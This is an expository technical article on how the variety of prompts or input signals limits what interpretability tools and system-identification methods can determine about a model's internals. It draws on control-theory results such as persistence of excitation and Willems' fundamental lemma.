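# Designing input data rich enough to identify what a model computes internally

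## Why the choice of inputs limits what can be learned about a model's internals

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers. Interpretability research tries to establish what those numbers represent and how the network uses them. In most of its methods, a researcher chooses some inputs, runs the network on them, records or alters the intermediate numbers, and looks for a pattern. For a language model, the inputs are texts, called prompts, and the prompt distribution is the set of prompts in a study together with how often each kind occurs. An auditor may want to know whether a model represents a statement as false while asserting it, which lie-detection probes aim to detect. But the auditor can learn only about differences that the prompts contain. Engineers and statisticians who study other kinds of systems have long had theories of how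 varied an input must be before measurements determine what is inside.

A small example contains most of the problem. Take one unit in a network whose activation, the number it produces, depends on two concepts. A concept is a property of a text that a person can label; here concept 1 is positive sentiment and concept 2 is the topic of food. Let c₁ be 1 when the text is positive and 0 when it is not, let c₂ do the same for food, and suppose that

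z = a·c₁ + b·c₂

where z is the activation. The auditor wants to know a and b. Unfortunately, every positive text in the prompt set is about food and every other text is neither positive nor about food. Then c₁ = c₂ throughout, and the formula collapses to z = (a + b)·c₁. If the unit reads 3 whenever both concepts are present, the auditor knows that a + b = 3. The unit may respond only to sentiment (a = 3, b = 0), only to food (a = 0, b = 3), or to both in opposite ways (a = 10, b = −7). A million more prompts of the same kind yield the same equation a million times. One positive text about something else, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, gives a directly, and subtraction gives b.

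*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of concepts to make this point and supplies two useful terms. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. In the example, the equivalence class is the line a + b = 3. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence determines it, either uniquely or up to a stated set of harmless changes. The sum a + b is identifiable from the matched prompts, but a alone is not.

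One extra prompt is enough only if the readings have no noise and the two contributions add. If each reading has a random error, more matched prompts improve the estimate of a + b, but the estimate of a improves only with more prompts in which the concepts differ. If the unit also has a term g·c₁·c₂, which appears only when both concepts are present, the auditor needs a positive text that is not about food to find a, a food text that is not positive to find b, and a text with both to find g. How rich the inputs must be depends on how many possibilities the auditor is willing to rule out beforehand.

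An auditor can also have the right prompts and still misjudge what a score measures. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compares two scores for a target concept T. One equals T and the other equals T + αN, where N is an unwanted "nuisance" concept and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the contaminated score is 1 or 1.5 when the target is present and 0 or 0.5 when it is absent. Both scores therefore rank every positive case above every negative one, so both have a perfect AUROC, the standard measure of ranking (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). This is true even if the test set includes all four combinations of T and N. The auditor can tell the two scores apart only by holding T fixed, changing N, and checking whether the score changes.

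### Tools for reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Below, "activation" means the whole vector for one token at one layer. The unit in the example is one entry in that vector. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods researchers apply to these vectors.

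A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled prompts to predict a concept from a model's activations, leaving the model unchanged. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so its learned weights define a direction in activation space. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers inserted into hidden layers. Like a thermometer reading, a probe's prediction does not explain what the model does with the information the probe detects.

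Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They address the difficulty that single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, because a network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, typically 16 to 128 times as large as the number of entries in the activation. Its training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features in use:

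‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖s‖₁

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, s is the list of feature strengths, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researcher then names each feature, often by looking at the texts that activate it. Newer tools use a language model to describe activations in words. According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), some of these tools are trained to reconstruct activations, some are trained on questions and answers about the text the target model is processing, and others need no training.

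Other tools change the computation as it runs. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Patching many components and connections in turn can reveal a circuit, a subset of them that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task. Steering adds a vector to the activations to change one concept in the output. The vector is often the average activation on prompts that have the concept minus the average on prompts that lack it.

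Probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and activation patching all depend on a choice of text: the labelled examples for a probe, the source of the training activations for an SAE, and the pair of prompts for a patch. Zhang and colleagues note that a circuit is always relative to a particular behaviour, a metric, and a contrast between two inputs.

For steering, a short calculation shows how the dependence works. Suppose concept 1 adds a vector u to the activation and concept 2 adds a vector w. Let the two labels agree in a share ρ of the prompts, both among prompts that have concept 1 and among those that lack it. Concept 2 is then present in a share ρ of the first group and 1 − ρ of the second. The difference between the two averages is

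u + (2ρ − 1)·w

If the concepts always agree, the steering vector is u + w, which is the a + b problem again with vectors in place of numbers. At 90% agreement (ρ = 0.9), it is u + 0.8w. The second term vanishes only at ρ = 0.5, where the concepts vary independently, and only then does the vector steer sentiment alone.

### When no input would help, and when the right one is missing

An auditor who cannot choose between two explanations, θ and θ′, should find out which of two problems is responsible, because the remedies differ. Let f(x; θ) be what the auditor would measure on input x if θ were correct. Structural identifiability fails if f(x; θ) = f(x; θ′) for every permitted x, so no input can separate the explanations. Excitation fails if some permitted x would separate them but the data contains no such x.

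Suppose a model multiplies its input x by w and then by v, so the output is v·w·x. This model is structurally unidentifiable from its outputs: doubling w and halving v leaves every output unchanged, so no choice of x will reveal w to someone who sees only outputs. Someone who can also read the intermediate number w·x can learn w from a single nonzero input. *Examining the impact of forcing function inputs on structural identifiability* (2024) likewise recommends additional measurements or a reformulated model when parameters never affect the measured outputs. More informative data can resolve "practical" unidentifiability, as *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains, but it cannot resolve the structural kind unless the new data changes what is being measured. Joshi and colleagues offer the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and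 one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up won't distinguish them, however many times it is repeated, but testing them with a magnet will.

The a + b example is a failure of excitation. A case from outside AI shows the same failure in a system that changes over time. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, model how students learn and forget. In a version with one topic, mastery k lies between 0 and 1, practice raises it at rate r·(1 − k), and forgetting lowers it at rate λ·k. Under steady practice these balance at

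k = r / (r + λ)

An observer who sees only this settled level of mastery can work out the ratio of the learning rate r to the forgetting rate λ, but neither rate separately. A student who learns and forgets quickly looks the same as one who learns and forgets slowly. When a student stops practising, mastery decays at rate λ alone, so the observer can measure forgetting directly. The practice schedule must therefore include a rest period, however many students the data cover. Kostanian and Beklaryan conclude that calling a parameter a "forgetting rate" does not make it one, and the same caution applies to the labels given to features and probes.

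Control theory distinguishes identifiability from persistence of excitation. *Identification of Switched Linear Systems* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls them "closely related but different concepts". Identifiability conventionally requires only that different parameters give different behaviour for *some* sufficiently rich input, whereas persistence of excitation concerns whether the input actually used was rich enough. *Online Identification of Time-Varying Systems Using Excitation Sets and Change Point Detection* (2024) likewise defines structural identifiability by the existence of a suitable input signal, and reserves "practical identifiability" for the combination of model structure and signal richness that leads to small confidence intervals. However, *Model structures and structural identifiability* (2021) finds no consistent terms in the literature to distinguish identifiability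 in general from identifiability under particular inputs, so a claim that something "is identifiable" may mean either.

The word "permitted" in the definition also matters, because practical or ethical constraints can rule inputs out. With language, logic can too. Every prime number above 2 is odd, so no prompt can contain an even prime above 2. An auditor can still compare odd primes with odd non-primes, and odd non-primes with even non-primes, which is enough if the two concepts contribute additively. If the unit responds to them in combination, the auditor needs all four cases to work out the combination, and collecting more text cannot supply the missing one because it does not exist.

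### How an auditor differs from a control engineer

A control engineer typically has to infer a physical system's unknown parameters by sending in a signal and recording a few noisy outputs. An auditor of a neural network can have much better access. The parameters are weights stored in a file, and the auditor can record any activation. Rerunning the model on the same prompt with randomness switched off should give the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a note comparing research on neural networks with research on brains, lists as the first advantage of studying networks that researchers can get the responses of all neurons to arbitrarily many stimuli.

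An auditor who has the weights still has to identify a and b from the opening example, because they are not weights. They relate the unit to sentiment and food, which are labels that people put on texts and which appear nowhere in the weight file. The unit's weights multiply numbers from the previous layer, which are themselves computed from earlier layers. Unlike the engineer, who knows from the equations what the parameters mean and wants their values, the auditor has the values and wants to know what an activation stands for and how later computation uses it.

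Tools from control theory can still apply to neural networks. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) treats a trained network as a nonlinear state-space system whose state is the full set of hidden activations. It approximates the network as linear around a given input, then identifies which directions in the activations respond to small input changes and which of those influence the output. This helps an auditor distinguish between missing a direction because the prompts never change the activations along it and missing it because those changes don't affect anything the auditor measures.

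Not every auditor can see a model's internals. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that teams inside a company may have full access to internals and training pipelines, while external researchers often have only black-box access, meaning they see a deployed system's inputs and outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party access depends on the developer's discretion and often stops at this level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that developers have a security reason to limit access, because activations and gradients (the sensitivities of the output to each internal number) make it easier to reverse-engineer a model and perhaps recover its weights. To reduce this risk, it suggests interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers, or evaluations on the developer's premises.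 An auditor with black-box access is in the same position as the engineer and cannot determine a quantity like w in the two-step chain, whatever prompts the auditor writes.

### The input-output law, the direction and the mechanism

The question of what a model computes can refer to three things, and inputs rich enough to identify one may not be rich enough to identify another. The first is the input-output law, the rule that connects prompts to outputs. The second is the direction, the line in activation space along which the activation moves when a concept changes. The third is the mechanism, the steps by which the model produces and uses an internal quantity.

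Networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations. For example, two small networks might each take three numbers, x, y and z, and output their sum. Network A computes x + y in a hidden unit and then adds z, while Network B computes y + z in a hidden unit and then adds x. Their outputs match on every input, so no experiment on outputs alone can distinguish them.

A probe does not show which network computes x + y either. The layer before any addition holds x, y and z separately, so a linear probe there can read off x + y perfectly in both networks, though only network A ever computes it. The probe has found a real direction, but reporting it as evidence that the network computes x + y would be a mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies this mistake as a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what the researcher claims. Joshi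 and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a concept is decodable, which a probe tests, from the causal question of what happens to the output when someone changes the representation of that concept.

Patching the hidden unit can show that the two networks compute their outputs differently. Suppose the auditor runs each network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the value of its hidden unit with the value from a run on (4, 5, 3). Network A then adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12, while Network B adds 1 and 8 and outputs 9. If the auditor had used only inputs in which x and z are equal, x + y would equal y + z on every input, so the hidden units would always agree and every patch between such inputs would produce the same output in both networks. The auditor therefore needs varied inputs even when intervening on a model. In networks this small, the auditor could look at which inputs connect to the hidden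 unit, but this shortcut is seldom available in a language model, where a concept reaches a unit through many layers.

Even a successful patch does not fully identify the mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the information a component represents, the information later computation uses, and the component's role. If changing a component changes the output, that result may be consistent with several accounts of what the component does. To choose among them, a researcher has to state the proposed operation and predict where an effect should appear and which other quantities should stay the same.

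Redundancy makes this harder. If several pathways are each sufficient for a behaviour, removing any one of them changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations. It recommends restricting the class of admissible explanations to address underspecification, and testing the system in richer ways, typically through more targeted interventions, to address overdetermination. An auditor can also address underspecification by finding a prompt on which the explanations make different predictions, as in the a + b example. A better prompt may not be enough when pathways are redundant, and the auditor may have to disable two of them at once to see what either one does.

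## Theorems for linear systems: when an input is rich enough

The unit in the sentiment-and-food example has no memory, so the auditor only has to choose which combinations of concepts occur. In a system with memory, the output also depends on earlier inputs, and the order in which inputs arrive matters too. Control theory has an exact account of how varied an input must be when such a system is linear, meaning that it obeys

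x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + D·u(t)

Here u(t) holds the m numbers an engineer feeds in at step t, and y(t) holds the outputs. The state x(t) is a list of n numbers that holds whatever the system retains of its past. A, B, C and D are fixed matrices that the engineer does not know. The engineer records a run of T steps and tries to work out from this record how the system would respond to any other input.

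### Measuring the variety in an input

The usual measure compares the input with shifted copies of itself. For a single input over five steps, the Hankel matrix of depth 3 is

```
u(0)  u(1)  u(2)
u(1)  u(2)  u(3)
u(2)  u(3)  u(4)
```

Each column is a window of three consecutive inputs, and each row is the input shifted one step further. An input is persistently exciting of order k if its Hankel matrix of depth k has full row rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. With m inputs, each row becomes a block of m rows, and all k·m rows must be independent. Three short inputs give three different orders:

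| Input | Rows at depth 3 | Relation between rows | Highest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) | All three are equal | 1 |
| Sine wave: 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1), (0, −1, 0) | The third is minus the first | 2 |
| Pulse: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) | None | 3 |

The pulse has the highest order of the three inputs, even though it is mostly zeros. A longer recording would not raise the sine wave's order. Any sine wave of frequency ω satisfies u(t+2) = 2cos(ω)·u(t+1) − u(t), so the first two rows always determine the third. Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Time-Series Training Dataset through Lens of Spectrum* that each added frequency raises the order by two, so five sine waves of different frequencies reach order 10. Yang and Lee (2026) prove in *A note on input signal generators* that T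 independent draws from a uniform distribution have, with probability 1, the highest order possible for a single input of length T, which is (T + 1)/2 rounded down.

To see what the order buys, take a system whose output is a weighted sum of the last three inputs:

y(t) = θ₁·u(t−1) + θ₂·u(t−2) + θ₃·u(t−3)

Under the constant input, every output equals θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃, and the engineer learns only the sum, as with a + b. Under the sine wave, u(t−3) is always −u(t−1), so the engineer learns θ₂ and the difference θ₁ − θ₃ but cannot separate θ₁ from θ₃. The three outputs after the pulse are θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ in turn.

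### The fundamental lemma

In that system the state is just the last three inputs, which the engineer chose. Usually the state is hidden and its starting value unknown. Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, proved the central result for this harder case, now known as the fundamental lemma. It applies to controllable systems, those in which a suitable input can drive the state from any value to any other. Suppose the input is persistently exciting of order n + L. Then every trajectory of length L that the system can produce, inputs and outputs together, is a weighted sum of the windows of length L in the recording:

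w = g₁·w₁ + g₂·w₂ + … + g_N·w_N

where w₁ to w_N are the N = T − L + 1 recorded windows. One sufficiently varied run therefore determines all the others.

The order must exceed the window length by n, which Willems and colleagues call "somewhat surprising". The L inputs and the n numbers in the state at the start of the window together determine a trajectory of length L. The recorded windows must therefore cover every combination of both, but the engineer controls only the inputs. The extra n orders ensure that the input also moves the state in every direction.

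van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues (2020), in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets*, give a direct proof. Suppose that some weighted sum of the state and the next L inputs were zero throughout the run, which would leave one combination untested. The system's equation turns this relation into another that reaches one input further ahead. Repeating the step n times gives n + 1 relations between the state and the next n + L inputs. But an input of order n + L leaves room for at most n independent relations, so these n + 1 must depend on each other. It follows that the weights on the inputs are all zero, and then that the weights on the state are zero in every direction in which the inputs can push it. In a controllable system those are all the directions, so the supposed relation does not exist.

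The minimum length of the run comes from counting. At depth n + L, the Hankel matrix has (n + L)·m rows and T − (n + L) + 1 columns, and it needs at least as many columns as rows:

T ≥ (n + L)(m + 1) − 1

For n = 2 and L = m = 1, the minimum is 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 steps, and the pulse 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 achieves it. An engineer can recover the full behaviour of a single-input system from inputs and outputs by using windows of length n + 1. The input must then be persistently exciting of order 2n + 1, which takes at least 4n + 1 steps, or 401 when n = 100.

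Even then, the recording determines the matrices only up to a change of coordinates in the state. For any invertible matrix S, an engineer can replace x by S·x and adjust A, B and C so that every output stays the same, just as doubling w and halving v left v·w·x unchanged. The lemma is therefore a theorem about the input-output law. An engineer who can record the state finds A and B in the coordinates of that recording, and needs an input of order only n + 1.

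### Inputs that work for every system and inputs that work for one

The lemma shows that order n + L is enough, but not that it is necessary. In *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) call an input universal if the recording it produces determines the trajectories of length L for every controllable system with n state numbers, whatever the starting state. They prove that an input is universal if and only if it is persistently exciting of order n + L. For any input of lower order, they construct a controllable system and a starting state for which the recording does not determine those trajectories. Among single-input systems, almost every controllable system has such a starting state, while with several inputs the failure may affect only some systems.

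A system with one state number shows how this happens. Let x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), and suppose the engineer records x while holding u at 1. A universal input would need order 2, and a constant has order 1. If a = 0.5, b = 1 and the state starts at 2, it stays at 2. It also stays at 2 if a = 0 and b = 2, so the engineer learns only that 2a + b = 2. Similarly, steady practice in the model of learning and forgetting gave only the ratio of two rates. If the first system had started at 0, the same constant input would have produced the states 0, 1 and 1.5, and the engineer could have worked out b = 1 from the second state and then a = 0.5 from the third.

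For one particular system, a shorter input can be enough from any start. Shakouri and colleagues give the example of a two-step delay, where n = 2 and the output is the input from two steps earlier. If the engineer feeds in 1, 0, 0, the pairs of input and output are (1, p), (0, q) and (0, 1), where p and q depend on what was in the system at the start. Whatever p is, the first and third pairs are independent, so together they span every possible pair. Three steps therefore determine all trajectories of length 1, where a universal input needs five. But an engineer who chose this input because the system was a two-step delay would already know what the experiment is meant to identify.

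Partial knowledge is the more realistic case, and Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2026), in *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification*, show when it shortens the experiment. They mostly assume that the engineer records the state. Persistent excitation of order n + 1 then takes at least nm + n + m steps, whereas some kinds of prior knowledge allow as few as 2n + m. With n = 100 and m = 10, that is 210 steps instead of 1,110. In a single-input system, knowledge that only bounds the parameters does not shorten the experiment, because every universal input must still be persistently exciting of order n + 1. Exact knowledge can reduce the number of steps considerably, as in an example with three state numbers and one input where the engineer knows most entries of A and B and must find two numbers. Three steps are enough instead of seven, even though the system is not controllable.

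Yang and Lee ask a different question, namely how often an input of too low an order actually fails. For systems with one input and one output, they combine earlier results into three cases and then add a theorem about the middle one:

| Order of excitation | Earlier results | What Yang and Lee add |
|---|---|---|
| Below L | The recording falls short from every starting state | |
| From L to n + L − 1 | For almost every system, it falls short from some starting state | For almost every system, it is sufficient from almost every starting state, if the run is long enough |
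| n + L or more | The recording is sufficient from every starting state | |

One theorem covers inputs that a small linear system could generate, including sums of sine waves and almost all random sequences. Such an input can recover a system of known size n with order n + 1 instead of 2n + 1, and in 3n + 1 steps instead of 4n + 1. For n = 100, it needs 301 steps instead of 401.

Even if almost every starting state works, a recording can easily start near one that doesn't. In the one-state example, the only bad starting state is the level at which the state settles, and any stable system under a constant input drifts towards that level. If an engineer starts recording late, the state will be close to the bad value, and a little noise will hide the remaining difference. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025), in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, study stable systems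 under a stricter requirement, that the state and input together keep covering all directions for as long as the run lasts. The starting state cannot help meet this requirement because its effect fades. For a single input, they show that n + 1 shifted copies of the input must themselves keep covering all directions, whatever the starting state.

### From input sequences to prompts

In the simplest case for an auditor, each prompt gives one reading, which is a weighted sum of m concept labels. Each prompt is a separate run, and nothing carries over from one to the next. With n = 0 and L = 1, persistent excitation of order n + L reduces to order 1, which means that the prompts' concept vectors must span the m-dimensional space. The matched sentiment-and-food prompts, (1, 1) and (0, 0), span only a line, so a prompt such as (1, 0) is needed to span the plane. For 20 concepts, 20 well-chosen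 prompts can be enough, or 21 if the reading also has an unknown baseline. If every pair of concepts may have a joint effect, there are 190 more unknowns, and the minimum with a baseline rises to 211.

This condition covers only the concepts on the auditor's list. If an unlisted concept always accompanies a listed one, the listed concept's weight will include the effects of both, and checking the rank of the matrix won't detect the problem.

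When an auditor asks how earlier tokens affect later ones, it matters whether the variety in the input comes from separate prompts or from successive positions in one prompt. van Waarde and colleagues extend the lemma to several runs by placing the runs' Hankel matrices side by side. Together, q runs can reach order k even if none does so alone, but each must last at least k steps, and their total length must be at least k(m + q) − q. For order 3 and a single input, one run of five steps can be enough, and so can three runs of three steps: (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Runs of two steps do not meet the condition, however many there are. For example, a two-step delay that starts empty outputs only zeros during its first two steps, so an auditor could not learn from such runs how it responds to input. Similarly, an auditor who suspects that an instruction affects the model 2,000 tokens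 later needs prompts at least that long, and using more short prompts is no substitute.

Using separate runs can help when readings are missing or the system is unstable. Van Waarde and colleagues recover a system with two state variables from a 20-step recording in which missing readings left three usable pieces of five, six and six steps. They also simulate an unstable chemical reactor whose state grows to about 100 million during a single 20-step run, which makes the numerical method fail. Five runs of six steps give an almost exact answer.

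In the lemma, overlapping windows from a single run count as separate evidence because A and B are the same at every step. An auditor who treats successive tokens of one long text as separate samples relies on a similar assumption about the model. Starting a new prompt for each sample avoids this assumption by clearing the context, but it also returns the model to the same starting point. The auditor can vary the starting point by placing different texts before the passage under study.

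The larger obstacle is the state size n, since the order needed grows with it and nobody knows its value for a language model. In a standard transformer, n is not a fixed number. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers of many sequence models as linear operations whose coefficients may depend on the input. In softmax attention, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, the state available to each channel of a layer grows with the token's position, so at the thousandth token it can hold about a thousand numbers. The paper also measures how much of this memory a model uses on a given text by computing the rank of the matrix that maps past inputs to later outputs. For that text only, the rank is a lower limit on the state size of any equivalent step-by-step system.

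One can also estimate n from the model's outputs. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arrange next-token scores, called logits, in a matrix with a row for each history (the text so far) and columns for possible continuations. They prove that this matrix has rank at most d at every position exactly when the model is equivalent to a system that updates d state numbers by multiplying them by a matrix that depends on each new token. Low rank means that the row for any history is a weighted sum of the rows for some d basis histories, as *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains. This would be a close counterpart of the fundamental lemma, with a fixed set of texts in place of the recorded windows.

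In the language models that Golowich and colleagues examined, however, the rank is only approximately low. The singular values, which measure the size of the matrix's independent components, shrink steadily with no cutoff at any particular d. For the open model OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value is roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536. Because the exponent is above 0.5, for any given accuracy some fixed rank is enough however large the matrix grows, but that rank can be enormous. If the same law continued indefinitely, about 8,600 components would account for half of the sum of squared singular values, and 90% would take more than 10 trillion. These figures are very sensitive to the exponent, and close predictions of the next token may need far fewer components. Still, an auditor cannot look up n for such a model and can only choose how much error to accept. The lemma also does not apply to the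 equivalent system, because that system's matrix changes with each token, while the lemma assumes that A and B are fixed. Researchers have extended the lemma only to particular classes of nonlinear systems.

An auditor who can read activations needs a universal input less than an engineer who must fix the whole input in advance. The auditor can run some prompts, check which directions the activations have covered, and add prompts to fill the gaps. For a linear system, this check is exact. Shakouri and colleagues (2026) state that noise-free data determine A and B only when the recorded states and inputs together have rank n + m, unless the engineer has precise prior knowledge of the parameters. By the same reasoning, identifying a linear map that reads a 4,096-entry activation requires 4,096 linearly independent activations, unless the auditor can rule out some directions beforehand.

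In practice the rank is hard to compute reliably, because some directions vary so little that rounding or noise determines whether they are counted. Kanai and colleagues had this problem with deep state-space models, which alternate linear systems with nonlinear functions. They replaced the rank with the summed strength of the largest frequency components in the signals that enter each linear layer. Higher scores, which indicate more varied signals, correlated with better performance of the trained models on some tasks and worse performance on others.

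## Theorems for nonlinear systems and neural networks

An input can fully meet the linear condition and still leave part of a nonlinear system hidden. Suppose a system responds to the previous input and to its cube:

y(t) = a·u(t−1) + b·u(t−1)³

An engineer who uses only the values +1 and −1 might choose the sequence 1, 1, −1, 1, 1. It is persistently exciting of order 3, the highest order that five steps allow. But u³ = u for both values, so every output equals (a + b)·u(t−1) and the engineer again learns only the sum a + b. A longer random sequence of the same two values reaches a higher order but still doesn't separate a from b. Adding zeros doesn't help, because 0³ = 0. A single input of 2 gives the output 2a + 8b, which together with a + b determines both a and b.

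The order of excitation measures how an input varies over time, but identifying the cubic term requires the input to vary in size. An auditor can make the same mistake with labels. Let s be the sentiment of a text, from −1 for a scathing review to +1 for a glowing one, and suppose that a unit's activation is a·s + b·s³. If every prompt is either scathing or glowing, a unit that responds in proportion to sentiment (a = 1, b = 0) has the same activations as one that responds only weakly to mild opinions (a = 0, b = 1). A mildly positive review with s = 0.5 distinguishes them, with activations of 0.5 and 0.125.

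### Exciting the transformed input

Engineers can repair the linear theory if they know which kinds of nonlinearity to expect. A Hammerstein system applies a fixed nonlinear function ψ to the input and passes the result to a linear system. Berberich and Allgöwer (2019), in *A trajectory-based framework for data-driven system analysis and control*, assume that ψ is a weighted sum of r known functions, with unknown weights:

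ψ(u) = a₁·ψ₁(u) + … + a_r·ψ_r(u)

If the values ψ₁(u) to ψ_r(u) are treated as r separate inputs, the system is linear in them. The fundamental lemma then applies, provided that these transformed inputs are persistently exciting of order n + L. In the cubic example, the transformed inputs are u and u³. These are identical on a sequence of +1 and −1, so the condition fails even at order 1.

The run must now last at least (r + 1)(n + L) − 1 steps. With n = 2 and L = 1, that is 5 steps for a linear system with one input, 8 if the engineer allows for u and u³, and 32 for ten functions. An engineer who is unsure of the nonlinearity can add candidate functions, but each one lengthens the experiment, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true function is not a combination of those on the list. The term g·c₁·c₂ in the sentiment-and-food example is a transformed input of this kind, and the auditor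 needed an extra prompt to find it.

When the nonlinearity comes after the linear system, Berberich and Allgöwer transform the outputs instead. This works only if the nonlinearity is invertible, which rules out the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component of neural networks. A ReLU outputs max(0, a), so it maps every negative number to zero.

### Koopman embeddings

A nonlinearity can also sit inside the state's own dynamics, where transforming the input or output won't remove it. The Koopman approach replaces the state with a longer list of functions of the state, chosen so that the list evolves linearly. Shang, Cortés and Zheng (2024), in *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding*, give this example:

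x₁(t+1) = 0.99·x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.9·x₂(t) + x₁(t)² + x₁(t)³ + x₁(t)⁴ + u(t)

Each step multiplies x₁ by 0.99, so it multiplies x₁² by 0.99², x₁³ by 0.99³ and x₁⁴ by 0.99⁴. The list (x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁³, x₁⁴) therefore follows a linear equation with five state variables instead of two.

For any system with an exact embedding of this kind, Shang and colleagues prove a version of the fundamental lemma that doesn't require knowing which functions are on the list. The recorded windows must provide "lifted excitation": the vectors that combine each window's inputs with the values of the longer list at its start must span the whole space. With m inputs and a list of n_z functions, this takes at least m·L + n_z windows of length L. Their simulation has one input, five functions and L = 24, so it needs at least 24 + 5 = 29 windows, which is exactly the number in a single run of 52 steps. Predictions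 from that run matched the true trajectory. A neural network that learned its own list of functions from 100,000 runs of 100 steps came close, but its accuracy varied a lot between datasets.

The example also shows that a rich input may not be enough, because the starting state has to vary too. The input u never affects x₁, so if a run starts with x₁ = 0, x₁ stays at 0 and the three power terms contribute nothing, whatever input the engineer chooses.

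The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that an exact embedding exists. Shang and colleagues note that a nonlinear system may have none, even with an infinitely long list, and that there is not yet a general way to tell from recorded trajectories whether one exists. If one does, n_z replaces the n of the linear theory and is usually much larger. A language model seems unlikely to have a small exact embedding, because that would limit the rank of the matrix of next-token scores, and Golowich and colleagues found no such limit in the models they examined.

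An engineer can still use an approximate embedding to detect poor data. In *Koopman Operators for Generalized Persistence of Excitation Conditions for Nonlinear Systems*, Boddupalli, Hasnain and colleagues (2019) derived a condition on the rank of a dataset's frequency content after a Koopman transformation. When they tested it on a simulated gene circuit called the repressilator, datasets that failed the condition led to overfitted models that predicted poorly.

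### Systems that switch between modes

Some systems obey different linear equations at different times. In a switched linear system, an external signal selects one of a finite number of modes at each step, and each mode has its own matrices A, B and C. It might seem enough to excite every mode thoroughly, one after another. Consider, however, a system with one state number that starts at zero:

Mode 1: x(t+1) = u(t), y(t) = 0

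Mode 2: x(t+1) = x(t), y(t) = b·x(t)

In mode 1 the system stores the input and outputs nothing. In mode 2 it outputs b times whatever it has stored and ignores the input. An engineer who starts with zero stored and stays in either mode sees only zeros, and can discover b only by switching from mode 1 to mode 2. A language model could behave the same way if an instruction early in a prompt stores information that affects the output only when a particular question follows. Prompts that contain the instruction or the question, but never both in that order, would not reveal this behavior.

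Petreczky and Bako (2011), in *On the notion of persistence of excitation for linear switched systems*, conclude that for many such systems an engineer must test each combination of modes. They prove that for stable systems it is enough for every finite sequence of modes to keep recurring while the numerical input is suitable random noise. For a system with n state variables, the responses to all intermediate mode sequences of length 0 to 2n − 1 determine the behaviour. With n = 10, there are 20 such sequences if the system has one mode and 1,048,575 if it has two, though a particular system may need far fewer.

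A ReLU network also has modes, one for each pattern of on and off units. While the pattern stays fixed, each unit either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the network is linear apart from constant terms. Unlike the engineer, an auditor cannot select the mode directly, because the input and the weights together determine it. Petreczky and Bako describe a system of this type as a switched system connected in a loop to a device that generates the switches.

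The modes of a ReLU network, however, share their weights. Twenty units have about a million conceivable on/off patterns, but the network doesn't have a million unrelated sets of matrices to identify. *Sufficient Conditions for Persistency of Excitation with Step and ReLU Activation Functions* (Lekang and Lamperski, 2022) shows how much this can relax the requirements on the input. It considers a single hidden layer with known incoming weights and unknown output weights. Each unit has a boundary in the input space where it switches. If the units are step functions, which jump from zero to a fixed value, the input is rich enough if it moves along a continuous path that keeps crossing every unit's boundary, one boundary at a time.

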